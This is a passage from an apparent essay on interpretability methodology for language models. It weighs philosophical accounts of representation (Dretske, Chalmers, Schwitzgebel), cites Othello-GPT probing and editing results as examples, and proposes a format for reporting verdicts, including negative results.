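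The point about necessity seems right for a broad notion of following a rule. It also fits Dretske's account quite well, since meaning can explain why training gave a mechanism its role even if nothing in the model now uses that meaning. But whether a model uses the rule or heuristics that usually agree with it still matters to a verdict, because the two will give different outputs on unusual inputs.

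The point about sufficiency is a good objection to labelling a state by what activates it, but a weaker one to the full set of tests. Nothing in your brain responds to the neurons' resemblance to Argentina, so that resemblance would fail the test of use. The edits to Othello-GPT's internal board state, by contrast, tested predictions that could easily have failed. Cappelen and Dever accept that such data can support conclusions about content when combined with philosophical argument. The tests for semantic sensitivity already include that argument, because they use an account of what makes a state a representation.

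Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests using internal evidence to look for generalised attitudes, which resemble beliefs and desires but don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has something like a representation that the room is at 60 degrees and a goal of 70. A researcher can report that a model represents the man as the victim in this sense without settling whether the model has a mind or believes anything.

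Chalmers also answers the worry that what a state represents depends on the world outside the model. Researchers can include facts about the model's surroundings in their interpretation if they know them. Otherwise, they can use content that depends only on the model's internal states, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". For many explanations, it won't matter which kind of content they use.

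Unreliable answers need not prevent interpretation either. Chalmers suggests that if a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, it may have a false belief. If its answer changes with the prompt, it may have no stable belief, or one that holds only in certain contexts. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this condition "in-between believing" in people. Llama's answers about the ten apples seem unstable in this way, so saying simply that it believes there are ten, or fourteen, would be misleading.

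### How to report a verdict

A useful report states the model and task, the inputs tested, the conditions met, how much of the behaviour the state explains, and which rival explanations remain. For Othello-GPT it might look like this:

| | Verdict on Othello-GPT |
|---|---|
| Model | The version trained on 20 million random games |
| Task | Predicting legal moves |
| Inputs | Random games and edited boards, with weaker evidence for the last few moves |
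| Conditions met | Probes read 99.6% of squares correctly. Different move orders that reach the same board nearly always get the same continuations. Edits change the moves as predicted and can produce the matching mistakes. The evidence that training selected the state is indirect. |
| Behaviour explained | After an edit that changes a disc's owner, average errors against the new board fall from 2.72 to 0.10 |
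| Rivals left | Clock neurons and other late-game shortcuts |

How much a finding explains can depend on how behaviour is measured. In the invented example about the bandage, removing the victim state would change none of the model's answers, but the state explains a good deal of the model's confidence. A report should give both figures. It should also give separate results for the model's mistakes, since an explanation can fit nearly all of the model's successes without explaining its mistakes.

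A negative result needs to be reported in as much detail as a positive one. If a probe fails, the researcher may have looked in the wrong layer or, as with the first linear probes on Othello-GPT, for the wrong property. If an ablation has no effect, another component may have taken over the ablated component's role. A negative result therefore shows only that a particular method didn't find a particular state in the places it examined.

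We can be more confident that a model isn't using part of a sentence's meaning when researchers also find what it uses instead. We have good evidence that a model isn't using the victim's identity for a task if it picks the last noun across many new sentences, its logits don't depend on who was bitten, and editing its internal record of the last noun changes its answers. The model might still use the victim's identity to translate the same sentences into French.
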